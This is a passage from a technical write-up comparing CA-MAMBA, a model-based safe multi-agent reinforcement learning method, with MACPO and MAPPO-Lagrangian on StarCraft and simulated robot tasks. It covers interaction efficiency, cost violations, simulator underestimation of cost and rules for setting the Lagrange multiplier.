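Shmueli and Shperberg then tested whether MAPPO-Lagrangian could match CA-MAMBA on both cost and win rate with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 times as many interactions as CA-MAMBA. They left out one configuration in which CA-MAMBA never won. Of the other 23, MAPPO-Lagrangian had matched CA-MAMBA in 10 by 10 times as many interactions, in 13 by 20 times and in 18 by 50 times. The median configuration therefore needed between 10 and 20 times as many. With 50 times as many interactions, MAPPO-Lagrangian was ahead on both measures in 18 of all 24 configurations.

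The saving is similar when measured by the number of limits met. CA-MAMBA met 5 of the 12 nonzero limits after 100,000 interactions, and MAPPO-Lagrangian needed a million to meet as many. No method met a limit of zero losses after 100,000 interactions.

On simulated robots with a speed limit, CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as the two baselines after a million interactions, and all three methods ended within a cost limit of 25. With ten times as many interactions, MAPPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than CA-MAMBA on one of the three robots. It also met much tighter cost limits on all three robots, which CA-MAMBA's standard version had failed to meet.

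The advantage was less clear in another set of StarCraft tests, which used a cost similar to a collision count. Each pair of moving units that came too close added 1 to the cost. On 9 of 10 maps, CA-MAMBA won more often after 100,000 interactions than MACPO did after a million, but it had a lower cost on only 4.

### Fewer interactions, but not safer ones

CA-MAMBA learned faster than MACPO but incurred more cost per interaction. On the Ant robot with two agents, its average cost reached 83 after 800,000 interactions, more than three times the limit, before falling to 17. Over the first million interactions, its episodes exceeded the limit by a combined total of about 14,500, while MACPO's excess was close to zero. Over the whole of training, CA-MAMBA had the lower total cost, at about 23,000 over a million interactions compared with 93,000 for MACPO over ten million, and it ended with more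 than twice the reward. Its cost per interaction was still about two and a half times MACPO's.

CA-MAMBA also needs more computing time. On the map with eight soldiers a side, it took about 16 hours to complete 100,000 interactions, while MAPPO-Lagrangian could complete about 2.4 million in the same time. Needing fewer interactions is therefore most useful for teams that learn on real equipment, where interactions are slow or expensive. There is less reason to learn a simulator if a fast one already exists.

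### Where the saving comes from

CA-MAMBA differs from MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian mainly in its learned simulator, which lets it use each real episode many times. After every episode, the simulator takes 60 training steps, and the actors then go through four rounds of updates, each on a new batch of imagined sequences. The critic's wider view cannot explain CA-MAMBA's lead, because the other two methods also have centralised critics.

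On the eight-soldier map, much of the lower cost came from learning to win sooner. The simulator helped even when training put no weight on cost: the same learner had a cost of 5.28 after 100,000 interactions, compared with 8.00 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Adding the multiplier reduced the cost further, to 2.05.

Messages may also have contributed, since the StarCraft agents used them and the baselines did not. Testing whether the critic's view matters would require training CA-MAMBA without messages and with critics that each receive only one agent's summary. The messages would have to be removed because they put information about teammates into every summary. Shmueli and Shperberg did not run this experiment.

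### Acting without messages

An experiment on the three simulated robots tested what happens when the agents stop exchanging messages while acting. The simulator still used messages, both to learn and to generate its imagined sequences. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs, after a million interactions with a cost limit of 25.

| Robot | Reward with messages | Reward without | Cost with messages | Cost without |
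|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, four agents | 1,574 ± 304 | 1,657 ± 162 | 0.5 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.9 |
| Ant, two agents | 1,836 ± 678 | 1,491 ± 80 | 17.4 ± 15.1 | 19.4 ± 30.3 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 2,527 ± 229 | 982 ± 1,303 | 16.6 ± 2.0 | 64.4 ± 103.8 |

Without messages, the four-agent Ant lost no reward, and the two-agent Ant's drop was within the spread between runs. HalfCheetah lost more than half its reward, and its average cost rose well above the limit. The lower reward was already visible at 500,000 interactions, so it is probably a real effect. The higher cost is much less certain, because at 900,000 interactions the average cost was slightly lower without messages (2.9 compared with 3.9), and with a tighter limit of 5 it was also lower at the end of training.

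This experiment changed the actors' input and left the critic's the same. It also put the agents at a disadvantage, because they trained with messages in imagined rollouts and then had to act without them. Agents trained without messages from the start might learn to manage with only their own observations.

### Why imagined cost was too low

Training in imagination works only if the simulator's costs resemble real ones. Shmueli and Shperberg compared simulated and real costs over 14-step periods and found that the simulator underestimated costs in 17 of 18 runs. With the standard multiplier, the underestimate averaged 33% on the eight-soldier map and 35% on HalfCheetah, although the three HalfCheetah runs ranged from 4% to 68%.

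They prove that the gap is exactly the sum of two kinds of error:

$$J_C^{\text{real}} - J_C^{\text{imagined}} = \sum_{t=0}^{13} \gamma^t \big(B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t)\big).$$

$B_c$ is the average error in the predicted cost of the current step. $B_V$ is the average error in predicting the team's next situation, measured by its effect on the predicted cost of the remaining steps. In the StarCraft battles, $B_c$ was less than 1% of the real cost, so the simulator predicted the cost of a given situation fairly accurately. But $B_V$ was positive in every run, which means the next situations it predicted were too safe on average. On HalfCheetah, the estimates of both errors were too small to account for the gap, so its cause there is unclear.

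One possible source of error, specific to teams, is that the simulator draws each agent's next state independently, given the current situation and actions. Suppose a gust of wind pushes two drones together on 10% of steps, and they collide only if both are pushed. If the simulator draws the two pushes separately, both occur on only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of steps, so it predicts a tenth of the real collisions. Giving the critic a view of both drones would not help, because it learns from the same simulated steps. The experiments did not measure how much this contributed to the shortfall.

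A safety margin could in principle make up for the simulator's errors. For costs between 0 and 1, the theoretical margin is $13.1\,\epsilon_c + 83.2\,\epsilon_P$, where $\epsilon_c$ bounds the error in predicted cost and $\epsilon_P$ bounds the error in the predicted next state. Once $\epsilon_P$ exceeds 0.16, the margin is useless because it is larger than the largest possible cost over the period, about 13.1. The training data could not show that $\epsilon_P$ was that small.

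### Why real cost should set the multiplier

CA-MAMBA needs no margin because it adjusts the multiplier according to real cost. Suppose the budget is 10 and imagined costs are a third too low. If the multiplier depended on imagined cost, it would stop rising when that cost fell to 10, while the real cost was still 15. Because it depends on real cost, it keeps rising until the real cost falls to 10.

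The actors still learn from imagined cost advantages, but CA-MAMBA rescales these to a standard spread before applying the multiplier, so their absolute sizes matter less than their relative sizes. If the simulator underestimates every cost by the same factor, the rescaling removes the error from the update.

Shmueli and Shperberg compared several ways to set the multiplier on the eight-soldier map, with a cost limit of zero and 100,000 interactions. A multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal weight after rescaling.

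| Rule | Final multiplier | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 ± 0.95 | 63% |
| Driven by imagined cost | 0.22 | 2.49 ± 0.43 | 95% |
| Driven by real cost | 0.54 | 2.05 ± 0.42 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 ± 0.20 | 97% |

The multiplier was higher with the real cost signal, as expected, but the difference in the resulting cost was within the spread between runs. The difference was larger on HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, where the average cost was 87.0 with the imagined signal and 16.6 with the real one. The runs also varied widely there, and one of the three with the imagined signal ended within the limit.

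The real signal is accurate but slow to take effect, because it arrives once per episode and CA-MAMBA uses a small step size. If the team lost all eight soldiers in every battle, the multiplier would rise by $8 \times 0.00004 = 0.00032$ per battle and take 3,125 battles to reach 1, but the whole budget of 100,000 interactions allows only about 3,000. A multiplier fixed at 1 avoids this delay. On HalfCheetah, it met the tight limit of 5 in all six runs with about the same reward. With the looser limit of 25, it restricted the policy more than necessary and reduced reward by 10% to 25%.

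Using real costs to update the multiplier does not help if the simulator misses a danger completely. Suppose a safe action has no reward and no cost, while an unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, but the simulator predicts zero cost for both. Real violations raise the multiplier after every episode, but the predicted cost advantage it multiplies is zero, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action. This is most likely when violations are rare, because the simulator then has few examples to learn from. Shmueli and Shperberg did not measure how often their simulator predicted the steps on which StarCraft units died.
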